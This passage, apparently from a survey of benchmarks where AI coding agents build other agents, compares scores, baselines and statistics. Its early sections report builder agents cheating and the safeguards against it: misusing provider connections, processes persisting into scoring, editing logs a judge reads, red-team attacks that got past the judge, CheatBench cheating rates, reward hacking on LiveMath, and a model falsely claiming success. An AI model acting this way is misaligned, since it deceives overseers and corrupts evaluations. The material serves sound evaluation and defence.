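| The builder can misuse its permitted connection to a model provider. | A router outside the builder's container passes on permitted calls and blocks the rest. |
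| Programs that the builder started can keep running during scoring. | The system stops every running process when the session ends. |
| The builder can edit the logs that the judge reads. | An external log records the builder's actions and any reasoning its harness outputs. The builder cannot read or change this log. |
| Submitted code runs with the scorer's privileges. | The code runs in an extra container with restricted privileges, between the builder's session and the final scoring. |

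These measures are sound by ordinary security standards, and they rely less on a judge noticing something odd. For example, a router that blocks a forbidden model works even if nobody reads the log. The judge is still needed to catch cheating that breaks no technical barrier, such as a submission that follows the wording of a rule without doing the required work.

Zhou and colleagues report that Breakwater caught every attack they list: all 22 from the test of plain Harbor and the six that had got past the judge. However, they tested the safeguards on the same attacks they had designed them to stop. This shows that the repairs work, but it is much like reporting a score on the development set. The equivalent of a hidden test set would be new attacks by people who had no part in designing Breakwater, knew how it worked and could adapt after each failure.

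The 28 attacks were not a random sample of everything a builder might try. Even if they had been, detecting all 28 would be compatible with a true detection rate of about 90%. A more capable attacker than MiniMax M3.1 Flash might also have carried out the same plans more successfully. The paper presents Breakwater as a set of practices for all future long evaluations, but this evidence is too limited to support that.

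Strict checking can also penalize honest builders. In Singularity-Bench's language-model training task, the judge failed a submission from GLM 5.3 working in Codex. Zhou and colleagues reviewed it by hand, found an ordinary programming mistake that did not affect the score, and accepted the result, which would otherwise have scored zero. Human review of every flag is a good way to correct false alarms, but it doesn't catch cheating that the judge fails to flag.

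### How often do builders cheat without being told to?

The red-team study cannot show how often builders cheat unprompted, because its builders were told to cheat. Zhou and colleagues mention one spontaneous violation, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. In an informal run of an earlier version of the harness task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tested its harness on models that the rules excluded.

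CheatBench provides rates, though for other kinds of work. Each task makes clear that the agent should do the work honestly, then gives it an opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and a file elsewhere on the computer contains the coordinates. Coming across a clue to the file does not count as cheating, but trying to read it does. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents in ten categories, and the overall rates ran from 11% to 78%. Five of the nine show how much the category matters:

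| Agent | All ten categories (%) | Software engineering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 15 |

In CheatBench, GPT-6 Sol cheated in every episode in some categories, but in software engineering it never looked for the existing fix. Its overall rate would therefore poorly predict how it behaves when building an agent, which CheatBench does not test. Phan and colleagues also point out that a low rate shows only that an agent ignored those particular opportunities to cheat, not that it is honest.

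They also added short reminders to the tasks, such as "Don't cheat!" The reminders often reduced cheating substantially but did not end it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. The Meta-Agent Challenge's threat of disqualification may therefore discourage some builders, but it can't replace the technical barriers.

Two of the challenge's builders appear in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of reward hacking there, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, 76.1%. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the auditor passed all 24 of their trials. Much of this difference is probably because BAITBENCH offers shortcuts on purpose, while the challenge tries to remove them. Some could come from cheating that the auditor missed. Opus 4.6's high rate on BAITBENCH is another reason to have a different model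 check its verdicts, although a model that often cheats is not necessarily bad at recognising cheating.

### Scoring a run that cheated

Before accepting a task into OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues told agents to get a high score on it without doing the engineering, in some cases with access to the scorer's source code. After the main evaluation, they audited all 2,912 ordinary trials and gave a zero to any trial in which deliberate cheating had reached the graded work. This changed the scores of eight trials and did not change any model's rank. More than eight trials involved cheating, because some had already scored zero before the audit.

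Lu and colleagues left the flagged trials in their averages at their original scores, despite the warning about disqualification. This is reasonable if every attempt to cheat failed, because the score still reflects the agent the builder produced. But each average covers only three trials, so a single successful cheat could distort it badly. For example, raising one trial from 0.2 to 0.8 would add 0.2 to the average.

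The choice of rule also affects builders whose attempts to cheat fail. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.22 in mathematics with its flagged trial included and would have averaged 0.32 without it. Under OWE-Bench's rule, a trial would also have kept its score if the attempt to cheat failed and never reached the graded work.

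## How well do current systems build agents?

In the first half of 2026, most builders in the Meta-Agent Challenge produced agents that scored below the human-built baseline, often far below it. By November, the best builder in Singularity-Bench roughly matched Claude Code, a widely used commercial product, and the other ten fell short. Builders do better when they start with a working agent, though some of the improvement comes from how researchers measure success.

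### Scores in the Meta-Agent Challenge

Lu and colleagues ran 39 combinations of builder and subject, three times each. The table gives average scores on the hidden tests. Bold marks a score above the baseline, and a dash marks a combination they did not run.

| Builder | Mathematics | Science | Programming contests | Software bugs | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-built baseline | 0.733 | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.637 | 0.326 |
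| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | – | 0.609 | **0.393** |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **0.744** | 0.572 | **0.557** | 0.443 | 0.262 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | **0.783** | 0.383 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.296 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.617 | 0.541 | 0.300 | 0.393 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 0.245 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.217 | 0.296 | 0.266 | 0.293 | 0.180 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | – | 0.323 | **0.345** |
| GLM-5 (GLM-5.1 in the last two) | 0.355 | 0.542 | 0.231 | 0.476 | 0.255 |
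| MiniMax M2.5 (M2.7 in the last two) | 0.306 | 0.363 | 0.260 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.350 | 0.257 | 0.027 | – | – |

Only five of the 39 averages beat the baseline. Four came from Claude models and one from DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). No builder beat the baseline in science or software bugs. A similar share of individual runs, 17 of 117, scored above the baseline's average.

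The mathematics scores for MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5 look like a mistake in the paper. One of MiniMax's runs has a score of 0.298, but on a test of 60 problems, solving 17 gives 0.283 and solving 18 gives 0.300. None of the six scores behind these two averages matches a whole number of problems out of 60, but all six match a whole number out of 198, the size of the science test. The true mathematics scores of these two builders are uncertain, so the count of five could in principle change.

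The published results stop at Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. One new version can make a large difference. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.609 on software bugs and 0.393 on command-line tasks, compared with 0.443 and 0.262 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models showed no such jump from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4. Lu and colleagues tested Opus 4.7, their strongest builder, only on those two kinds of task, so it has no score in mathematics, science or programming contests.

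### A weak baseline in three subjects

Lu and colleagues conclude that builders rarely match human-engineered agents. "Human-engineered" fits the baseline for software bugs and command-line work, which is Terminus-2, but the baseline for the other three subjects appears to be the minimal, untuned agent. They list this baseline as "Human Baseline" in the results, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the minimal agent as a lower bound on what a simple program can achieve.

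This makes most of the results in those subjects worse for the builders than the headline suggests. In 18 of 21 combinations, a coding agent worked for up to 12 hours and produced something that scored lower, on average, than a simple program it could have written in the first few minutes. Many of the low scores therefore reflect a builder failing to deliver a working agent or making a simple design worse, rather than falling short of expert engineers.

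It also makes the three wins in those subjects less impressive. The assignment recommended techniques such as majority voting, which can improve on a single answer without any new idea from the builder. Sonnet 4.6 had a modest success in mathematics, where it beat an untuned agent by three problems out of 60.

Only 18 of the 39 combinations compare a builder with serious human engineering, and the builder wins in two of them. The results also depend on the choice of baseline. Lu and colleagues also ran OpenHands, which averaged 0.544 on software bugs and 0.285 on command-line tasks. If OpenHands had been the only baseline in these two subjects, Opus 4.7 would also have won on software bugs and Sonnet 4.6 on command-line tasks, raising the headline count to seven.

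Neither comparison shows how a builder would do against a person under the same conditions. People spent far more than 24 hours developing Terminus-2 and OpenHands, but nobody tuned them for these tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, the inner model. A human engineer with the same 24 hours, development set and model might do better or worse than either agent.

### Could the five wins be luck?

The size of each win is easier to judge in tasks than in decimals:

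| Builder and subject | Tasks solved in each run | Baseline's three runs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 46, 47, 48 of 60 | 45, 45, 42 | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.6, mathematics | 46, 41, 47 of 60 | 45, 45, 42 | 0.7 |
| Opus 4.6, programming contests | 164, 189, 187 of 323 | 176, 179, 183 | 0.7 |
| Opus 4.7, command line | 35, 32, 38 of 89 | 28, 28, 31 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, command line | 28, 31, 33 of 89 | 28, 28, 31 | 1.7 |

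Opus 4.6's two wins are effectively ties, because each is by less than one task, while its runs differ by 6 problems in mathematics and 25 in programming contests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead is also smaller than the differences between its runs.

The evidence is stronger for Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics and Opus 4.7 on the command line, because every one of their runs beat every run of the baseline. If the builder's agents and the baseline were equally good, this would happen by luck about 5% of the time, since only one of the 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three gives the builder the three highest. Across 39 comparisons between equals, we would expect about two such results. Most of the builders here were clearly worse than the baseline, so the real number of lucky results should be lower, but two borderline wins out of 39 are still only moderate evidence.

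The choice of test problems is another source of error. By the formula given earlier, the score of an agent that solves 75% of problems has a standard deviation of 0.056 on a 60-problem test, which is slightly more than Sonnet 4.6's lead of 0.050. Running the test three times doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same 60 problems.

The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that figure implies. Both agents face the same problems, so an unusually easy set helps both, and only the problems on which they differ affect the lead. Lu and colleagues publish totals but not results for each problem, so the number of problems on which the agents differ is unknown. Suppose Sonnet 4.6's agent solves six problems that the baseline misses and misses three that the baseline solves. If each agent were equally likely to win each of these nine problems, Sonnet 4.6's agent would win six or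 more about 25% of the time. If Opus 4.7's agent gained 12 problems and lost 6, the corresponding chance would be about 12%.

Opus 4.7's result on the command line is therefore the best evidence in the challenge that a builder can beat a human-built agent. It leads by twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4.6 does, and its opponent is a properly engineered agent.

### Large differences between runs

Of the 39 combinations, 13 had a standard deviation above 0.1 across their three runs. Six of the nine builders exceeded 0.1 on software bugs, the most of any category, and none did on command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.168, 0.500 and 0.068 on software bugs, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.600, 0.512 and 0.216. In science, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.565, 0.585 and zero.

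Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much a builder varies, but these gaps are too big to be mostly measurement error. The baseline runs the same program three times, so its results vary only because the inner model behaves differently from run to run, and their standard deviation never exceeds 0.053. A builder writes a new program in each run, so most of the extra variation must come from differences between those programs.

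An average can therefore misrepresent what a builder can do. Without its zero, Sonnet 4.6 would have averaged 0.575 in science, close to the baseline's 0.597. Nine of the 39 combinations had at least one run above the baseline's average, and five beat it on average.

A company could take advantage of this by running a builder several times and keeping the agent with the best development score. That would probably eliminate most broken agents, since they usually do badly on the development set too. It would not reliably find the best working agent, because small differences in development scores are often luck. The figure of nine overstates the benefit because it counts each builder's best hidden score, which assumes perfect selection.

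### One bug fix decides the lead in Singularity-Bench

Zhou and colleagues tested newer builders on six tasks, one of which was to write a harness for a coding agent. Each builder was a language model working in either Claude Code or Codex. On the harness task, the human-built baseline, Claude Code, scored 0.438, and the builders scored as follows:

| Builder's model | Working in Claude Code | Working in Codex |
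|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.468 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 0.421 | 0.256 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.348 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.322 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 0.309 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.300 | 0.226 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.076 | 0.285 |

Opus 5.5 is the only builder that beat the baseline. Nine of the 15 results behind each score are for kernels and six are for attempts to fix bugs. One bug fix is worth 1/15, or 0.067, which is more than twice Opus 5.5's lead of about 0.03. The lead breaks down as follows:

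1. On kernels, Opus 5.5's harness averaged 0.447 and Claude Code averaged 0.507. Over nine of the 15 results, this costs Opus 5.5 about 0.036.
2. Opus 5.5's harness fixed bugs in three of six attempts and Claude Code in two. The extra fix adds 0.067.
3. The total is 0.067 − 0.036, or about 0.031.

Without the extra fix, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 0.401, behind both Claude Code and Kimi K3. If Claude Code had made the same fix, it would have scored 0.504 and taken a clear lead. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as near parity, which is fairer than calling it a win.

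The extra fix and the rest of the Opus 5.5 harness's advantage over Claude Code came with MiniMax M3 as the inner model, where the harness averaged 0.341 and Claude Code 0.107. Claude Code did better with the other two inner models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, averaging about 0.60 to the harness's 0.53 or so. Claude Code is an Anthropic product, but none of the three inner models is, so this baseline might have been harder to beat with a Claude model.

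These scores also come from one session per builder. Opus 4.6's harnesses for fixing software bugs scored between 0.216 and 0.600 in the Meta-Agent Challenge, and Singularity-Bench doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 is more consistent. Another session could also change the order of the five scores in the middle of the table, which lie between 0.285 and 0.348.

Near parity is still a strong result, since Opus 5.5 wrote its harness in six hours and professional engineers maintain the product it nearly matched. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, most builders could not match a minimal program in mathematics or science. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so comparing them can't measure progress exactly, but it suggests that the best builders of late 2026 are considerably better than those in Lu and colleagues' table.

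High cost doesn't seem essential, either. Opus 5.5's session cost $85 in model charges, while Kimi K3 working in Claude Code scored 0.421 for $3.46. The difference between their scores is smaller than the gain from fixing one bug.

### Improving a working agent

In VeRO's main study, Ursekar and colleagues compared Claude Code with a simple coding agent of their own, which had VeRO's full set of tools, a library of agent designs and the option of delegating work to sub-agents. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average scores in per cent over three runs:

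| Task | Original agent | Improved by Claude Code alone | Improved by VeRO's own builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions in several steps) | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | 38 | 43 | 55 |
| SimpleQA (looking up facts) | 61 | 65 | 73 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60 | 58 | 64 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 87 | 88 | 86 |
| Average | 50 | 53 | 61 |

VeRO's own builder gained 12 to 19 points on the three tasks that depend heavily on tools. The changes in science and mathematics were small enough to be chance, since the science test has only 100 questions. A stronger model helped a little. In another version of the builder, which relied more on delegation, Opus 4.5 averaged 59% and Sonnet 4.5 averaged 57%, and Opus did at least as well on every task. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 52%.

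In Ursekar and colleagues' experiment with Terminus-KIRA, described earlier, the original agent passed 27 of the 89 tasks. Three attempts to improve it produced agents that passed 27, 30 and 33. The best gained almost seven percentage points, but each setting had only one run, and the builder had practised on the same 89 tasks. All three new agents also failed some tasks that the original had passed.

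In August 2026, much of the same team released *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of work. The benchmark gives the builder a starting harness, feedback on development and validation tasks, and a fixed budget of test runs. The builder chooses one final version, and its score is the normalised gain over the starting harness on a hidden test set. The study covers 111 scored runs on four tasks, with five leading models as builders. Each model worked both in its own company's coding harness and in a common one.

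This design helps separate the model's contribution from that of the coding harness around it. Ursekar and colleagues found that changing the model in the common harness made more difference, on average, than moving a model between the common harness and its own. *HarnessOpt-Bench* also detects differences between successive releases of builder models on one of its tasks, OfficeQA. Some Singularity-Bench results suggest the opposite. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.076 in Claude Code and 0.285 in Codex, a bigger gap than the one between most of the models. But specific faults caused several of the low scores, and Ursekar and colleagues' 111 runs are better evidence about averages than Singularity-Bench's 11 single sessions.

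### AGL-SKILL and the specialised methods

Researchers have also developed special procedures for improving an agent's *skill*, a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material that the agent can consult. SkillOpt, for example, proposes small edits to a single skill document and keeps an edit only if the score on a validation set supports it. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) asked whether an ordinary coding agent could do as well without a special procedure.

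Each coding agent received a working target agent, a set of practice tasks with answers, and a budget of $5, $10 or $25. It could change the target agent's code, tools and prompts as well as its skill, and it decided when to run tests. The coding agents were Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in both Codex and GitHub Copilot. The target agent always ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

On average, the unguided coding agents beat SkillOpt, the strongest published method, on all five benchmarks. The "before" scores differ because Tsui and colleagues took SkillOpt's results from its own paper and measured their starting agent separately:

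| Benchmark | SkillOpt, before → after | Coding agents, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 0.361 → 0.475 | 0.277 → 0.694 |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 0.221 → 0.488 | 0.322 → 0.539 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 0.731 → 0.858 | 0.578 → 0.998 |
| SearchQA (answers from web snippets) | 0.759 → 0.802 | 0.764 → 0.824 |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 0.147 → 0.328 | 0.261 → 0.649 |

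The different starting points matter most on OfficeQA, where the coding agents finished higher than SkillOpt but gained less (0.217 versus 0.267). Measured by improvement rather than final score, the coding agents lead on four benchmarks instead of five.

The two most striking results are weak evidence of how well these builders design agents. On ALFWorld, almost every builder produced an agent that followed fixed rules and never called the language model. This is a sensible way to complete simulated household tasks, but the result is closer to a conventional program than to a better agent. On LiveMath, most builders found that the structure of the answer options revealed some of the correct answers, and their agents used the model only for the remaining questions. This is reward hacking, because the agent scores higher without getting better at mathematics. A hidden test set can't detect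 it if the hidden questions have the same flaw.

Without those two benchmarks, the average lead over SkillOpt falls from 0.15 to about 0.10, and most of the remaining lead comes from SpreadsheetBench. The gain there is large and seems to come from real engineering, because most builders added a step that repairs and retries failed code. However, the improved agents on the remaining three benchmarks cost more to run than the original, and the builders could raise the inner model's reasoning effort, so some of the gain could come from extra computing.

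The comparison also gave the coding agents more freedom, since they could rewrite almost the entire program while SkillOpt could edit only one document. The results show that a general coding agent with broad permissions can outperform a specialised method with narrow ones, but they don't show that SkillOpt's procedure is worse than having no procedure. A fairer test would limit the coding agents to the same document.

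Even so, the result is useful to anyone who wants a better agent and can score it reliably. On all five benchmarks, the coding agents also beat the human-written skills listed in SkillOpt's paper. Extra instructions for the builder did not consistently help, and the $25 runs scored only 0.03 higher on average than the $5 runs.

### Why does improving an agent look easier than building one?

Starting from a working agent helps mainly because it limits the damage from the builder's mistakes. GPQA Diamond appears in both the Meta-Agent Challenge and VeRO, so it allows a comparison. In the challenge, all seven builders started from nothing and scored below the minimal agent, by between 2.5 and 34 percentage points. In VeRO, the original agent scored 60%, and the versions produced by the seven builder configurations scored between 58% and 65%. The inner models differ, but neither benchmark gives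 much sign that builders can raise scores on science questions. The big difference is in the worst results. No version in VeRO scored far below the original agent, because the builder could fall back on the original code.

The two kinds of benchmark also define success differently, and lift can be large when the original agent is poor. VeRO's GAIA agent nearly quadrupled its score, from 7% to 26%, but still failed about three-quarters of the questions. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, a score of 26% against a baseline of 60% would be a clear failure.

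A supplied agent also gives the builder failures to diagnose. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), which studied adapting harnesses so that cheaper models can do the same work, found that a good diagnosis of failures mattered more than additional rounds of testing. According to the paper, a strong builder with accurate evidence of failures and a harness it can edit is well placed to work out specific repairs by itself. Showing the builder successful runs by stronger models did not consistently help. A builder that starts from nothing has no failures to study until it has written a first version, and in the Meta-Agent Challenge it then learns only which tasks failed.

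Newer models explain only part of the difference. The builders in AGL-SKILL, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are more recent than any in the Meta-Agent Challenge. But VeRO's best results came from Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the Sonnet 4.6 that struggled in most of the challenge's subjects.

Starting from scratch may be much less of a handicap for a strong builder. Both studies tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the inner model. Opus 4.7 wrote new agents that passed 35 of the 89 tasks on average, without seeing those tasks in advance. The best improved version of Terminus-KIRA passed 33, although its builder, Sonnet 4.5, had practised on the same tasks. The larger gains reported for improving agents therefore need not mean better final agents, but the builders and their budgets differed, so the comparison doesn't show that a fresh start is better.

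## What separates good builders from poor ones?

The same builder can write a good agent in one run and a useless one in the next, so the strength of its model can't fully explain how good its agents are. Lu and colleagues looked for other causes in the logs of how builders spent their time and in the code of the agents they produced, and the code was more informative.

### Time spent and tests run

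For every trial, Lu and colleagues took six measurements from the evaluation service's log:

- how long the session lasted
- how long the builder waited before its first test
- how many tests it ran
- what share of those tests ran successfully
- whether the tests came early or late in the session, on average
- the average gap between tests

Lu and colleagues subtracted each subject's average, so that high scores on an easy subject would not be credited to working habits, and checked how well each measurement predicted the final score. Longer sessions and longer gaps between tests went with higher scores. The other four measurements, including the number of tests, predicted little. They conclude that successful builders think longer between tests and use the evaluation service sparingly.

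The log can't show that builders do better by thinking longer between tests. The average gap between tests is roughly the session length divided by the number of tests, so if session length predicts the score and the number of tests doesn't, the gap will probably predict it too. A long gap may also include very little thinking. A draft that samples many answers to every problem can take hours to test, while one that crashes fails in seconds, so long gaps may partly result from having a working agent.

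A bigger problem is that the analysis compares different builders. Claude Opus 4.6 used all the available time in 13 of its 15 trials, while OpenAI's two models almost always stopped early. Opus 4.6 also scored higher than both in every subject they shared. Time and score would therefore correlate even if the extra hours did nothing to raise scores.

Comparing runs by the same builder in the same subject avoids this problem. In about 15 of the 39 builder-subject combinations, some runs used all the available time and others did not. The runs that used it all had the higher average in only about half of those combinations. The comparison is crude because it groups sessions that stopped after one hour with those that stopped after eleven, but it gives no sign that time alone helps. Opus 4.7 finished its command-line sessions 46% faster than Opus 4.6, with 23% fewer turns, and its agents scored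 much higher.

Some evidence on the other side comes from another Singularity-Bench task, in which the builder writes software that serves a language model to users. Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 on it at several levels of reasoning effort. Four runs stopped before the 12-hour limit, after 3.8, 7.2, 9.4 and 10.9 hours, and the longer a run lasted, the better its software performed. But GPT-6.1 Sol worked almost to the deadline at most settings and still fell short of the human-built software in every run except the one at maximum effort. With one run per setting, these results suggest at most that extra time helps a builder that still has good ideas to try.

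### Designs that worked

In mathematics, science and programming contests, the best agents built were simple. They asked the inner model for several answers in parallel and took a vote, varying the prompts so the answers would not all repeat the same mistake. They also ran code and adjusted their effort to the time left. None used a tree search, which explores many partial solutions and drops the weak ones, or a planner that assigns parts of the problem to other model calls.

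The instructions for the mathematics task suggested tree search, voting and running code, so the successful builders had to choose. Voting probably suits the hardware better because a single chip can work on many independent answers at once, whereas a tree search often has to finish one step before starting the next.

For software bugs and command-line work, the best agents were short loops with a few tools. The highest-scoring software agent, which Opus 4.7 wrote for Claude Haiku 4.5, works like this:

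1. Before the first call to Haiku, ordinary code pulls the names of classes and functions out of the bug report and searches the repository for them. Haiku therefore starts with a list of likely places to look.
2. The prompt sets an order of work (get oriented, locate the code, read it, diagnose the fault, fix it, finish) and asks for one small, focused fix.
3. Haiku searches the code, reads files with line numbers, and edits short passages.
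4. If Haiku tries to edit a test file, the harness refuses. Agents often change a test when they should be fixing the code it checks.
5. When Haiku asks to finish, the harness checks that the patch isn't empty and that the Python files have no syntax errors. If it finds a problem, it sends Haiku back to work.

The harness also marks the unchanging parts of the conversation for caching, which makes each turn cheaper and faster. This agent fixed 163 of 250 bugs, a score of 0.652. Terminus-2, the human-built baseline, fixed 159 on average and 168 in its best run.

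Each of these steps prevents one way of wasting an attempt, but none of them helps Haiku understand a bug. For example, the final check would accept a tidy patch that doesn't fix the bug.

Opus 4.7's best command-line agent, which solved 38 of 89 tasks, has different safeguards suited to command-line work. It has a special tool for writing files, since the command line's quoting rules can garble their contents, and its instructions explain how to install software without triggering questions that wait for a human reply. When Haiku signals that it has finished, the harness prompts it to confirm that every requirement is met, but only once, to prevent an endless loop of checking.

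Lu and colleagues don't report how often poor agents had these features, or how good agents perform without them. Many of the losing mathematics agents probably used voting too, since the instructions recommended it. The analysis is therefore better evidence that simple designs can work than that any one feature caused the good agents' success.

### How builders fail

Some poor builders wrote a minimal agent and stopped improving it. Others committed early to a bad design and spent the session fixing small faults in it when they should have started over. This may be why the number of tests a builder runs predicts so little. A builder may run few tests because it gave up or because it works carefully, and it may run many because it is stuck on trivial errors.

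Builders also rarely checked how much time was left, and many were still working when the session ended. Newer models still make mistakes about time. In one attempt at the model-serving task, GPT-6.1 Sol misread the elapsed time and stopped after 7.5 of its 12 hours.

Opus 5.5 managed its time much better across the Singularity-Bench tasks. When it had to train a language model, it started the main training run after 44 minutes and tied the training schedule to the clock so that the run would finish before the deadline. Zhou and colleagues also found that it took measurements before choosing a design and often decided in advance how it would select the final version. These habits plausibly explain its success, but the evidence for them comes from a close reading of Opus 5.5's own sessions, and weaker builders may have had some of them too.

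Several built agents managed time as poorly as their builders did and lost all their answers at the time limit because they had saved none. A few lines of code can prevent this by storing each answer as it arrives and returning the list shortly before the deadline. A builder that can write the rest of the agent can easily write those lines, but it has to anticipate the problem, because running a draft on the development set won't reveal it if the draft finishes in time.

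### Changing prompts or changing code

VeRO's builders mostly rewrote prompts. Ursekar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the changes builders made between tests. After the first round, builders attempted prompt changes more than half the time, and their edits became much less varied. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that builders fall back on prompts when more ambitious changes fail.

A version of the builder that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings averaged 54% over the five subjects, compared with 61% for the version that could change any part of the agent and 50% for the original agents. GEPA, a separate method that improves text by reflecting on failures, also averaged 54% under the same restriction.

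| Task | Text and settings only (%) | Any part of the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions in several steps) | 11 | 26 |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | 42 | 55 |
| SimpleQA (looking up facts) | 69 | 73 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60 | 64 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 88 | 86 |

The gap between builders that can change code and those that can edit only text is largest on GAIA, where the original agent has no tools. A builder that can edit only text cannot add any. Part of the advantage of changing code therefore comes from being able to add tools that were obviously missing, and the advantage may be smaller for an agent that already has good ones.

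Varied edits don't guarantee success either. The builder version that relied on delegation made the most varied edits, but with the same model it averaged only 57%. Even a correct repair may not raise the score. In one attempt to improve Terminus-KIRA, the builder fixed the tool-call crash described earlier and cut crashed or timed-out tasks from 41 to 27, but the agent passed no more tasks than before. The best of the three attempts left that fault in place and raised the score by shortening the text the agent had to process.

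*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure which parts of an improved harness account for the improvement. Its method, AHE, which several studies in earlier sections used for comparison, starts with a harness that has a single command-line tool. In each round, a program summarises why the agent failed, and the builder edits the harness and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. The method then checks these predictions against the next round's results and undoes edits that didn't help.

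The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% over ten rounds, with GPT-5.4 as both builder and inner model. Codex, a human-built harness, scored 71.9%. The 77.0% is probably somewhat inflated, because Lin and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for tuning and scoring and reported the best round.

They then added each new part to the starting harness by itself:

| Harness | All 89 tasks (%) | 30 hard tasks (%) |
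|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| With the new memory only | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0 | 46.7 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9 | 50.0 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4 | 46.7 |
| With all four | 77.0 | 53.3 |

The memory is a file of 12 lessons from earlier failures. The new tool is a much larger version of the command-line tool that also searches nearby files for hints about what the task requires. *Middleware* is code that runs between the model's steps, and here it forces a final check that resembles the benchmark's own grading. The system prompt has 79 lines of general rules.

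Lin and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from memory, tools and middleware, not the prompt. The scores for single parts all match whole numbers of tasks out of 89, which suggests each version had only one attempt per task. If so, the prompt lowered the score by two tasks and the middleware raised it by two, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. The memory's gain of five or six tasks is better evidence, though still not conclusive.

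The prompt may also do better in the full harness than by itself, because its rules depend on the other new parts. Removing it from the finished harness would test this more directly. The memory is also written advice, so the result doesn't mean that only code changes help. Specific lessons from past failures may be more useful than general rules.

A builder can also make an agent worse by continuing to add sensible features. The three helpful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when tested separately, but the full harness gained only 7.3. On hard tasks, memory alone beat the full harness by ten points, or three tasks. Lin and colleagues think several of the parts push the model to check its work, so a harness with all of them wastes turns on repeated checks.

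The builder's predictions suggest why it has trouble avoiding edits that break passing tasks. Of the tasks it expected an edit to fix, 33.7% did start passing, and it had predicted 51.4% of all the fixes. Both figures are about five times what random guessing would achieve. Of the tasks it expected an edit to break, only 11.8% did break, and it had predicted 11.1% of all the breakages, about twice as good as guessing. The builder had read detailed reports on the failures it was trying to fix, but it had less reason to look for problems in tasks that already passed.

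### Harnesses that suit one model

A sound design can still fail with a different inner model. GPT-6.1 Sol's Singularity-Bench harness did far worse with MiniMax M3 (0.072) than with GLM 5.3 (0.435), mainly because of its final check. The check stopped the model from finishing while a program was still running, or if the model had changed files without running any test, but it didn't require the test to pass.

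MiniMax M3 ended three of its five runs with a false claim of success, and the harness accepted it each time. One claim was for a GPU program that failed on a small input the model had never tried. A model that reports its results accurately could use the same harness without much harm, so testing with such a model might never reveal the harness's fault.

The harness Opus 5.5 built included an instruction to verify work before finishing. With this harness, MiniMax M3 ran the project's existing tests and fixed the easier of the two bugs. In Claude Code, it reported that it had fixed the same bug, but failed the hidden test. The extra fix put Opus 5.5 ahead of the human-built baseline. This result comes from a single run, and Zhou and colleagues say only that the instruction may have helped.

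Other harnesses made assumptions that held for some models and not for others:

| Builder | Assumption in the harness | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 in Codex | 800 turns are enough | Four runs with MiniMax M3 stopped after one to two of their four hours |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Codex | 400 turns are enough | Six runs stopped after 35 to 105 minutes |
| MiniMax M3 in Claude Code | Tool results don't need the tool's name | Kimi K3's host rejected requests and ended four runs |
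| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | Six turns without a tool call mean the model is stuck | A run with GLM 5.3 ended after an hour with no program in the graded file |

Most of these faults would be easy to fix once a builder had seen them, but a short trial never reaches turn 800.

The harness from Lin and colleagues adapted to other models much better. They had tuned it for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, and without further changes it also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of three models from other companies:

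| Inner model | Starting harness (%) | AHE's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 |

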